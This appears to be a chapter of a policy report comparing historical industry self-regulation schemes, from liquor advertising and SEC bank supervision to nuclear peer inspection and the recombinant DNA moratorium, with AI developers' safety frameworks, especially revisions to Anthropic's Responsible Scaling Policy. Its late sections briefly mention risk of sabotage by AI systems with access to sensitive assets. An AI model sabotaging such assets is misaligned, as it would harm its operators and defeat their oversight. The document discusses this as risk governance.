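Other distillers soon followed Seagram. On 7 November 1996, about eight months after the first breach, the trade association's policy board, representing about 90% of the spirits sold in the United States, voted unanimously to end the voluntary ban. It had lasted 60 years on radio and 48 on television. The association changed the rule to match what its members were doing and did not try to make Seagram comply.

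#### The market or the courts?

The Supreme Court may have helped when it struck down a state ban on advertising liquor prices in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* on 13 May 1996. The ruling made it much harder for legislators to restrict truthful advertising. Seagram's memorandum and its March advertisement both came before the ruling, so Freedom Forum's *Banned Commercials* is wrong to date Seagram's first purchases of television time to months after it.

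Falling sales therefore better explain why Seagram broke the ban. The ruling plausibly explains why the whole association followed, because a company that gave up the voluntary ban now had less to fear from a compulsory one. The ruling's effect was partly similar to that of *Burstyn v. Wilson*, which weakened Hollywood's reason to censor itself.

President Clinton urged the liquor industry to "get back on the ban", and Representative Joseph Kennedy proposed writing it into law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, considered an inquiry, but its members split 2–2 on 9 July 1997, with one seat vacant. An official at the Federal Trade Commission conceded that treating liquor differently from beer and wine would be hard to justify.

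Broadcasters did more to limit the damage. ABC, CBS and Fox refused liquor advertisements, and NBC advised its stations against them, partly to protect their income, because a public outcry over whisky could have led to restrictions on beer advertising too. Local stations gave in first. Within about five years, some 400 local television stations and 2,000 radio stations had carried liquor advertisements, according to figures from the distillers' association in Radio World's *NBC-TV to Air Liquor Ads*. NBC then became the first national network to accept them, but it gave up after three months when two congressional committees threatened hearings, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* (2002).

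Liquor advertisements stayed off the national networks for years after the distillers withdrew their promise. The networks controlled access to viewers and had their own reasons to keep refusing the advertisements, as the theatre chains had in Hollywood. Without the ban, the distillers had only a voluntary code on how to advertise, which restricted them much less.

This promise collapsed because a member broke it to compete with rivals outside the agreement. Even if every distiller had kept the promise, they could have kept losing customers to beer. The models of racing predict this danger of defection when an important competitor never signs.

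### The SEC's supervision of investment banks, 2004–2008

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created the Consolidated Supervised Entity program in 2004. The SEC had authority over broker-dealers, the parts of investment banks that trade securities, but not over their parent companies. Under the program, five banks let the SEC supervise the whole group: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The program resembled self-regulation because the banks chose whether to join, measured their own risks and could leave, although a government agency ran it.

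They agreed to open their books, document how they controlled risk and warn the SEC if their capital fell below 10% of their risk-weighted assets. They also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans, which are not backed by collateral.

In return, the banks could use their own mathematical models to calculate their brokers' capital. The ordinary rules require a broker-dealer to deduct a set percentage from the value of its securities, in case their prices fall. The SEC expected deductions set by the models to be about 40% lower in total, on average, so a firm with $10 billion in deductions would have about $4 billion more in countable capital without raising any money. The banks also had reason to join because the European Union planned to restrict the operations of American firms that had no supervisor for the whole group.

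The SEC had few people to enforce these terms. About thirteen employees monitored the banks, in teams of three, and seven more carried out inspections.

In March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash. Lenders refused to lend to it even against good collateral, and on 16 March it agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase with support from the Federal Reserve. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), Bear Stearns had met the program's capital and liquidity requirements. The liquidity requirement had prepared the bank to lose its unsecured funding, but it lost secured funding as well. This fits Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends, because the bank complied with a rule that did not protect it.

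The other four followed in September. On 15 September, Lehman Brothers announced it would file for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announced it would buy Merrill Lynch. Six days later, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies. The SEC closed the program before the end of the month, and compulsory supervision by the Federal Reserve replaced it.

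#### The SEC's verdict on itself

SEC Chairman Christopher Cox wrote in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that because banks could leave the CSE program whenever they liked, the SEC's mandate looked weaker and its supervision was less effective.

The Inspector General, the SEC's internal watchdog, found that the program had failed in its mission but put more of the blame on the supervisors. They knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed, and they did not try to reduce the amount. They also knew that its risk managers lacked mortgage expertise and sat too close to the traders to be clearly independent. The SEC had admitted four of the five banks before it finished inspecting them. The Inspector General did not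 claim that these failures caused Bear Stearns' collapse. The officials who ran the program called the report "fundamentally flawed".

Cox's explanation, that banks could leave the program, is incomplete. None of the five banks withdrew to escape an SEC demand, and a bank that left would have lost its lighter capital rules and complicated its business in Europe. Supervisors whose oversight was compulsory made similar mistakes. In 2009 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, noted that the supervisor of IndyMac, a failed mortgage lender, had given it satisfactory ratings despite known concerns. The option to leave may have made SEC staff more timid, but the Inspector General's findings suggest that they often did not try to make the banks change.

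#### Did the program make the banks riskier?

Critics have also said the program let the banks borrow more. John Coffee, a law professor, told the Senate in March 2009 that the SEC had in effect abandoned its old capital rule and "deferred to a system of self-regulation". He called this a race to deregulate (Coffee, 2009). Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, argued in 2008 that under the old method the banks would have needed substantially more capital to take on so much debt. Erik Sirri, who headed the division that ran the program, replied that the SEC "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004".

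Leverage is the ratio of a firm's assets to its equity, the owners' own money. At 30 to 1, a fall of just over 3% in the value of the assets wipes out the equity. GAO calculated the ratios for four of the five banks:

| Bank | 1998 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
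| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |

Leverage rose at all four banks after 2004, but three of them had leverage ratios of 28 or higher in 1998, under the old rules. Merrill Lynch's ratio stayed below its 2004 level until 2007. SEC staff told GAO that the banks generally had not used the new method to take larger positions.

Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, agrees that the permitted ratio did not change, but points out that the new way of counting capital let a bank expand without raising more. He adds that 1998 was itself a year of financial crisis, so a return to its leverage levels is not reassuring. He concludes that the rule may well have added to the banks' debts, but that nobody can tell by how much. This seems right, since the figures cannot show what the banks would have done without the change.

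The SEC had little power over the parent companies from the start and used it cautiously, so it did not lose a power it had once used well. Nor did the program end because a rival defected. AI developers have a similar arrangement, in which they write their own capability thresholds and agree to let government testers examine their models.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021–2025

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which started in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, promised to align their lending and investments with net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 banks with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). It depended on its members' continued consent, since they voted on its future and could leave.

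The departures began in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the American presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas production, and accelerated after he took office in January 2025. Large American banks left first, followed by Canadian banks and then banks in other countries (ESG Dive, 2025).

The alliance tried to keep the remaining banks by asking less of them. It loosened its membership requirements and in April published guidance with more flexibility on climate targets, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) describes. In August it paused its work and proposed to stop being a membership organisation. The members agreed, and it closed on 3 October 2025, less than a year after Trump's election. Its guidance remains public, and banks can use it without making any commitment.

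#### Antitrust and politics

Some American lawmakers alleged that membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance breached antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, so opponents can call it collusion when many banks promise each other to lend less to oil companies, even though a bank that did so on its own would be making a business decision. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025) reports that the first large banks left because they feared antitrust lawsuits.

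The effects of the antitrust threat and the change of government are hard to separate. Banks were already leaving for fear of lawsuits before Trump took office, so the new administration cannot have started the departures by itself. But the banks knew Trump had won the election, and a legal threat is more serious if the next government is likely to support it.

Another explanation is that the promise had never required much of banks, so they gave it up easily when it became inconvenient. The Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, reported in *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025) that banks were still financing new fossil fuel projects. It considered their climate targets too weak to meet global goals.

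Of the six largest American banks, all of which left the alliance, only Wells Fargo had also dropped its own net-zero goal by the time of the Sierra Club's report. Three Singaporean banks continued with their plans after the alliance closed. If the cost of the climate promise had been the main problem, more banks would probably have abandoned their targets too. This suggests that the banks left mainly to avoid the legal and political risk of a joint promise. The evidence is only moderate, because a bank can keep a 2050 target for many years without turning down a profitable loan.

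Competition probably played some part, since a bank that stays in a climate alliance may lose fossil fuel clients to one that leaves. But the exits began in the country where the political pressure was strongest, which suggests that the banks were responding to government more than competing for customers. The alliance never had strong enforcement power, so a loss of that power doesn't explain its end. It collapsed because an outside authority made membership itself a liability. In the liquor case, by contrast, politicians had wanted the companies to keep their promise but could not make them.

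A related alliance for asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money, lasted longer by giving up its central demand. It suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left. In October it announced that members would no longer have to commit to net zero portfolios by 2050, and it attributed the change to "jurisdictional realities" (Bloomberg Law, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

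## Historical cases in which self-regulation held

American nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, and continued after almost half the country's reactors passed to owners who sold electricity in competitive markets. Molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, then worked under strict safety rules while a new industry grew out of their research. Both schemes survived the kind of change that ended Hollywood's Production Code. But government backed both, so it is hard to tell how much the industry and the scientists achieved by themselves.

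### How nuclear companies police each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and said the industry must also set and police its own. Two months later, in December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted oil companies to set up something similar, so it described INPO's methods in *Changing Business as Usual*.

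Before the Three Mile Island accident, each nuclear utility kept largely to itself. Afterwards, utility executives saw that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), takes its title from this shared danger and describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The commentator Jack Devanney adds a financial reason, which is that plant owners in effect insure each other under the Price-Anderson Act, the law governing liability for nuclear accidents.

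At the time of the oil spill report, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant, watching how its staff worked and handled simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

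INPO then graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants got a 1, another 40–50% got a 2, and most of the rest got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

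The public never sees these grades, but the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees them and charges lower premiums for plants with better grades. It also requires owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. At the time of the oil spill report, no owner had ever tried to show equivalent oversight. Membership is legally voluntary, but a utility that left would risk losing its insurance.

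The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them, inspects plants separately from INPO. INPO alerts the NRC to serious problems. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit training programs. An INPO executive told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that accreditation is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to regulation.

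INPO needed years to gain authority. According to slides published by the Washington think tank CSIS, some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more power. The best-known test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the plant kept running until the NRC, the government regulator, ordered it to shut. When the company submitted a plan to restart, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and INPO's pressure helped to remove several top executives in 1988.

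Following INPO's advice can also save money. INPO executive Jeff Place said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). A utility that maintains its equipment well avoids some of these shutdowns and sells more electricity.

American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, but this does not prove that INPO works. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemical plants. Government rules, equipment and experience also changed over the same years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO's grades are secret, so outsiders cannot use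 them to settle the dispute.

### Competition reaches the nuclear plants

For decades, American utilities sold nuclear power at prices regulators set to cover the utilities' costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the nation's 103 reactors to independent producers, according to Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

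Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept:

effect of sale = (sold reactors after − sold reactors before) − (kept reactors after − kept reactors before)

If better equipment made emergency shutdowns rarer everywhere, the subtraction removes that common trend. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

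In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports that four measures fell at nuclear reactors that were sold (the median sale was in 2001), relative to reactors that were not: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates are imprecise because the events counted are rare, but the direction was the same in several versions of the analysis.

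The new owners also got more electricity from their reactors. Davis and Wolfram estimated an increase of about 10%, mainly from shorter outages, and *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) reports that extra costs used up only about 14% of the added revenue. Reactors that run for more hours have more chances to malfunction. A plant that produces 10% more electricity with the same number of malfunctions has about 9% fewer malfunctions per unit of electricity.

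Hausman's explanation is that competition made shutdowns more expensive for owners. A utility with regulated prices could recover much of its costs from customers even when a reactor was idle, but an independent producer lost the sales, so it had good reason to maintain the equipment. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents for a similar reason.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns, and found a much smaller effect. It was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result removes the evidence that safety improved but does not show that it got worse. So no one has detected harm from competition, although modest harm could be hard to detect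 in such rare events.

INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups of reactors, so the comparison cannot show what either contributed, but it does show that their combined oversight withstood a large change in the market. Deregulation also came with consolidation, which left three companies with more than a third of American nuclear capacity, so some of the improvement may have come from more experienced owners. Benson studied nuclear plants in 38 countries and found that market reforms greatly improved reliability in the United States and Canada but had little or no effect on it elsewhere. Competition therefore does not consistently improve reliability, which is only part of safety.

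Hausman warns that the measures do not capture the risk of catastrophe, that the result may depend on a regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered by chance a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reactor, had leaked through cracks and corroded the steel. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner held back the pressurised water, and it was not designed to do this.

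By then INPO had been inspecting American plants for about two decades. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that the industry had already considered in 1993 whether leaking acid could badly corrode a reactor lid. It judged this unlikely because plants would notice the leaks first, and the NRC agreed. The industry and its regulator thus relied on the same mistaken assumption, and INPO inspectors borrowed from other nuclear plants were unlikely to question what their whole industry believed.

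The NRC also had a chance to act sooner. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, criticises the agency for dropping an order that would have shut the plant for inspection. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the agency set up a task force that made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner, FirstEnergy, had fixed the organisational problems that allowed the damage.

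Davis-Besse also shows a weakness in the statistics. A corroding lid may not cause a fire or an emergency shutdown until it breaks, so a plant can look good on most of Hausman's measures while it approaches a disaster. The United States has had no major nuclear accident since 1979, but it avoided one in 2002 partly through luck.

### New owners and fewer inspections

Two of the conditions that supported INPO weakened in 2026. Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build new kinds of reactors. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for such reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Another hoped to join that year, while an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of these companies have never built a reactor,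 so they have not seen INPO's advice save them money.

INPO has had more success with other newcomers. It had 11 reactor developers in its supplier program and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. Developers need those agreements to protect their designs from rivals. This was a smaller problem when INPO's members mostly ran the same few types of reactor.

The NRC approved cutting resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified reducing inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But that culture developed under a regulator that could close a plant like Peach Bottom. If the regulator withdraws because self-regulation works, it may remove one of the reasons it works.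 It is too soon to see any effect on safety.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a dangerous germ, so a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

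The group's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. After four days, most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

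The moratorium lasted seven months. Several things probably made it easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and a scientist who cheated could not publish the results without revealing the breach. Nobody yet had a product to sell. The scientists also knew that a meeting would soon decide when they could continue, whereas a company that pauses an AI system may not know when it can start again.

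The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued its guidelines in 1976. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes them as a result of the Asilomar meeting. Much like an AI company's safety framework, they required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. Laboratories had to use more secure rooms and, for some work, weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab.

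#### From a promise to a condition of funding

Commercial interest in recombinant DNA came before the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, an early biotechnology company, opened in 1976. The patent application shows that some of the people involved already expected the technique to be worth money. It did not break the moratorium, which covered only certain experiments.

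The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were binding on institutions that took NIH money. A university that ignored them could lose its grants, so most academic scientists effectively had to comply. The NIH could not enforce the guidelines on companies that used private money. Congress considered extending the rules to these companies in 1977 and 1978 but passed no law. Companies generally said that they followed the guidelines anyway, and the NIH later created a procedure for voluntary compliance. The companies had good reason to cooperate, because a public scandal could have revived the legislation.

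From 1978 the NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines for recombinant DNA research. This looks more like learning than slipping standards, because experience and new experiments had suggested that most of the work was less dangerous than scientists had feared. But the new companies also wanted looser rules, and the rules became easier to follow while the commercial rewards were growing. The case therefore doesn't show whether companies would have kept to the strict 1976 rules once these became expensive.

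The scientists regulated themselves, in the strict sense, for about two years, from the letter to the guidelines. They did not intend to do so indefinitely, since they used the letter to ask the NIH to set up a committee to assess the risks and write guidelines. They succeeded in holding back voluntarily while the government prepared rules, and White House officials hoped AI companies would do the same when they called the 2023 pledges a bridge to government action.

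### Six cases compared

| | INPO | Recombinant DNA | Hollywood Code | Liquor advertising ban | SEC bank program | Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Held | Held, then became a funding rule | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Shared fate after an accident | Strong | Strong | Moderate: scandal could bring censorship | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Ability to see cheating | High, through inspections | Fairly high for published work | High: films are public | High: advertisements are public | Moderate: supervisors saw the books but had few staff | Low: loans are hard to judge |
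| Sanction that bites | Loss of insurance, shutdown, dismissals | Loss of federal grants from 1976 | Loss of the best theatres, until about 1950 | None | Hardly any in practice | None |
| State backing | Strong: the NRC can close plants | Strong from 1976, for funded work | Threat of censorship, weaker after 1952 | Political support without legal force | The SEC ran it but had little power over parent companies | Hostile politicians in the US |
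| Number of firms | 26 utilities in about 2010 | Few laboratories at first, then many | Five dominant companies | Distillers with about 90% of US spirits sales | Five | Nearly 150 at the peak |
| Entry of outsiders | Rare until the 2020s | Biotechnology companies from 1976 | Independent and foreign producers | Brewers and winemakers, never members | Unimportant | Many banks never joined |
| Cost of compliance | Partly repaid by reliability | High at first, then falling | Rising after television | Rising as distillers lost market share | Low, with lighter capital rules in return | Low at first, then legal and political risk |

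The number of firms does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Five investment banks should have been easier to organise than 26 utilities, but the banks' program failed. Being able to see cheating was not enough either. Seagram broke the liquor advertising ban openly on television, but nobody could punish the company. The banks were also exposed to one another's failures, as they discovered when lenders panicked in 2008, but they had no right to inspect each other and few ways to restrain a reckless rival.

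The clearest difference between the successes and the collapses is that the successes had both a serious penalty and a government body behind it. None of the four collapsed schemes had both at the end. A private penalty can work for a time, as it did in Hollywood, where the studios obeyed the Code while it controlled access to the best theatres. A regulator in the background is not enough on its own, since some utilities resisted INPO in its early years even though the NRC already existed.

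*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), by Cristian Trout, identifies similar reasons for INPO's success: peer pressure, public trust that any one company could destroy for all, and a constant threat of regulation. American electric utilities resisted government rules on toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The accident does not show that anyone broke the plan, and dams fail under regulation too. But the case fits Trout's account, and it suggests that INPO did not succeed simply because utilities are unusually responsible.

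Six selected cases cannot prove a cause, and it is easy to find a pattern among so few. If each of the seven features in the table were present in exactly two cases picked at random, any one feature would have a 1 in 15 chance of matching the two successes perfectly, because there are 15 ways to pick two cases from six. At least one of the seven would match about 38% of the time. Real features are not random or independent, and hindsight can affect the judgment of whether a penalty "bites", which makes the pattern even less certain.

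Successful bodies also leave better records. INPO still has staff who can explain its methods and regulators who praise them, while a voluntary scheme that faded after a few years may have left nothing to study. Both successes combined penalties with state backing, so the table cannot show how well either measure would work alone.

### Where AI companies fit

The leading AI developers are few, as the utilities and the investment banks were, and one developer's failure may harm the others. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. The argument is plausible, although Trout's employer insures AI and would benefit if developers took this risk seriously. It applies better to a catastrophe that discredits the technology than to a smaller accident, after which customers might move to a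 rival.

Outsiders can easily see when a company breaks a promise to publish a report with a model, just as they can see when a film lacks a seal. Promises about how a company uses a model internally are much harder to check because that use is hidden, as a bank's books are. Inspectors from rival firms would have the necessary expertise. Nuclear operators could admit such inspectors because their plants used a small number of known designs, but AI developers compete through the methods that inspectors would need to see. The oil spill commission expected similar trouble with drilling companies, which also feared that joint safety work might expose them to antitrust claims.

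The sanctions AI companies face are closer to the distillers' than to the utilities'. No private body can keep a developer from its customers, and Trout notes that insurance policies exclude or cap most catastrophic losses, so no insurer has the power the nuclear mutual has over its members. Government backing is mixed. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which resembles the support INPO gets from regulation. The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could force Anthropic to withdraw its models, but it was not enforcing a rule the industry had written.

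AI companies most resemble the cases where self-regulation collapsed in their exposure to competitors outside the agreement. Developers that have made few promises sell to the same customers as those that have made more, as brewers did in the liquor case. Keeping a promise to pause would hurt a company's business, as following the Production Code did in its last years. Protecting a model from theft is closer to following INPO's advice, because it also serves the company's own interest.

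## How the written promises changed from 2023 to 2026

The distillers' trade association had to hold a vote to end its advertising ban, but an AI company can rewrite its safety framework on its own. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. The old versions remain online, so anyone can check which promises the company retained, made conditional or deleted.

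### Anthropic's pause commitment and its emergency exception

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stricter safeguards for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. It promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic had adequate safeguards.

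In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, set a much lower bar by allowing Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if another developer was on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic promised in that case to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

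An exception for a near-disaster had become an exception for competition. A forecast about a rival was enough to trigger it, even if the rival was not malicious and had not released anything.

Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval between required tests from three months to six. Anthropic admitted in its log of changes to the policy (2026) that it had finished its latest tests three days late under the old rule. It argued that the short interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but normalization of deviance would look much the same from outside, since the company broke a rule slightly and then relaxed it. Another change was stricter, at least on paper, because it required Anthropic to argue that a model was well below a threshold instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

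Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model.

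### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pause commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised unconditionally to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. It moved the research institute RAND's Security Level 4, a stronger level of protection meant to stop theft by attackers working for a state, to its recommendations for the industry.

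The new policy also covered different risks. Anthropic added sabotage by AI systems that have access to sensitive assets, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. It also removed cyber operations, previously listed as a capability under assessment, and the policy no longer mentioned hacking. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals in the policy. Two months later, with this policy still in force, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos because of its hacking ability.

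In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It must also explain why it went ahead despite the risks. If part of its reason is that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the report. Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

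Anthropic also changed how its policy depends on competitors. It used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, gives the exact conditions. The two conditions that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

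- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay.

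None of these conditions requires a delay if a careless rival is close behind. A pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation, which it gave as its main reason for rewriting the policy.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to publish a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic kept only a higher threshold for AI research and retained the detailed case only as a recommendation to the industry.

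### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all developers do, so if only the careful ones stop, the careless ones set the pace of development. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.

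Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. He gave a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next major thresholds within two years. The old policy, as most people understood it, would then have required protection against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years.

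He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. Some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity, and because the evidence of danger was unclear, the public would probably think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He therefore thought the prisoner's dilemma was a poor model of the situation.

Karnofsky also said that under the old policy, staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

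He did not consider the old policy a failure. He wrote that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. That work required many departments to cooperate, and a public goal made them do it. He was less sure about security, where a focus on protecting model weights may have taken effort away from routine precautions. He concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

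One part of Anthropic's case is weaker than the rest. The company cited RAND's view that Security Level 5, the highest on its scale, is "currently not possible" to show that some standards were out of reach. But the standard it moved to the recommendations was Level 4. Karnofsky may be right that such protection would require a long pause, but he gave no cost estimate that outsiders could check.

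Company statements also emphasized competition more than Karnofsky did. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct flaws in the policy's design. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

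### A broken promise or an honest one?

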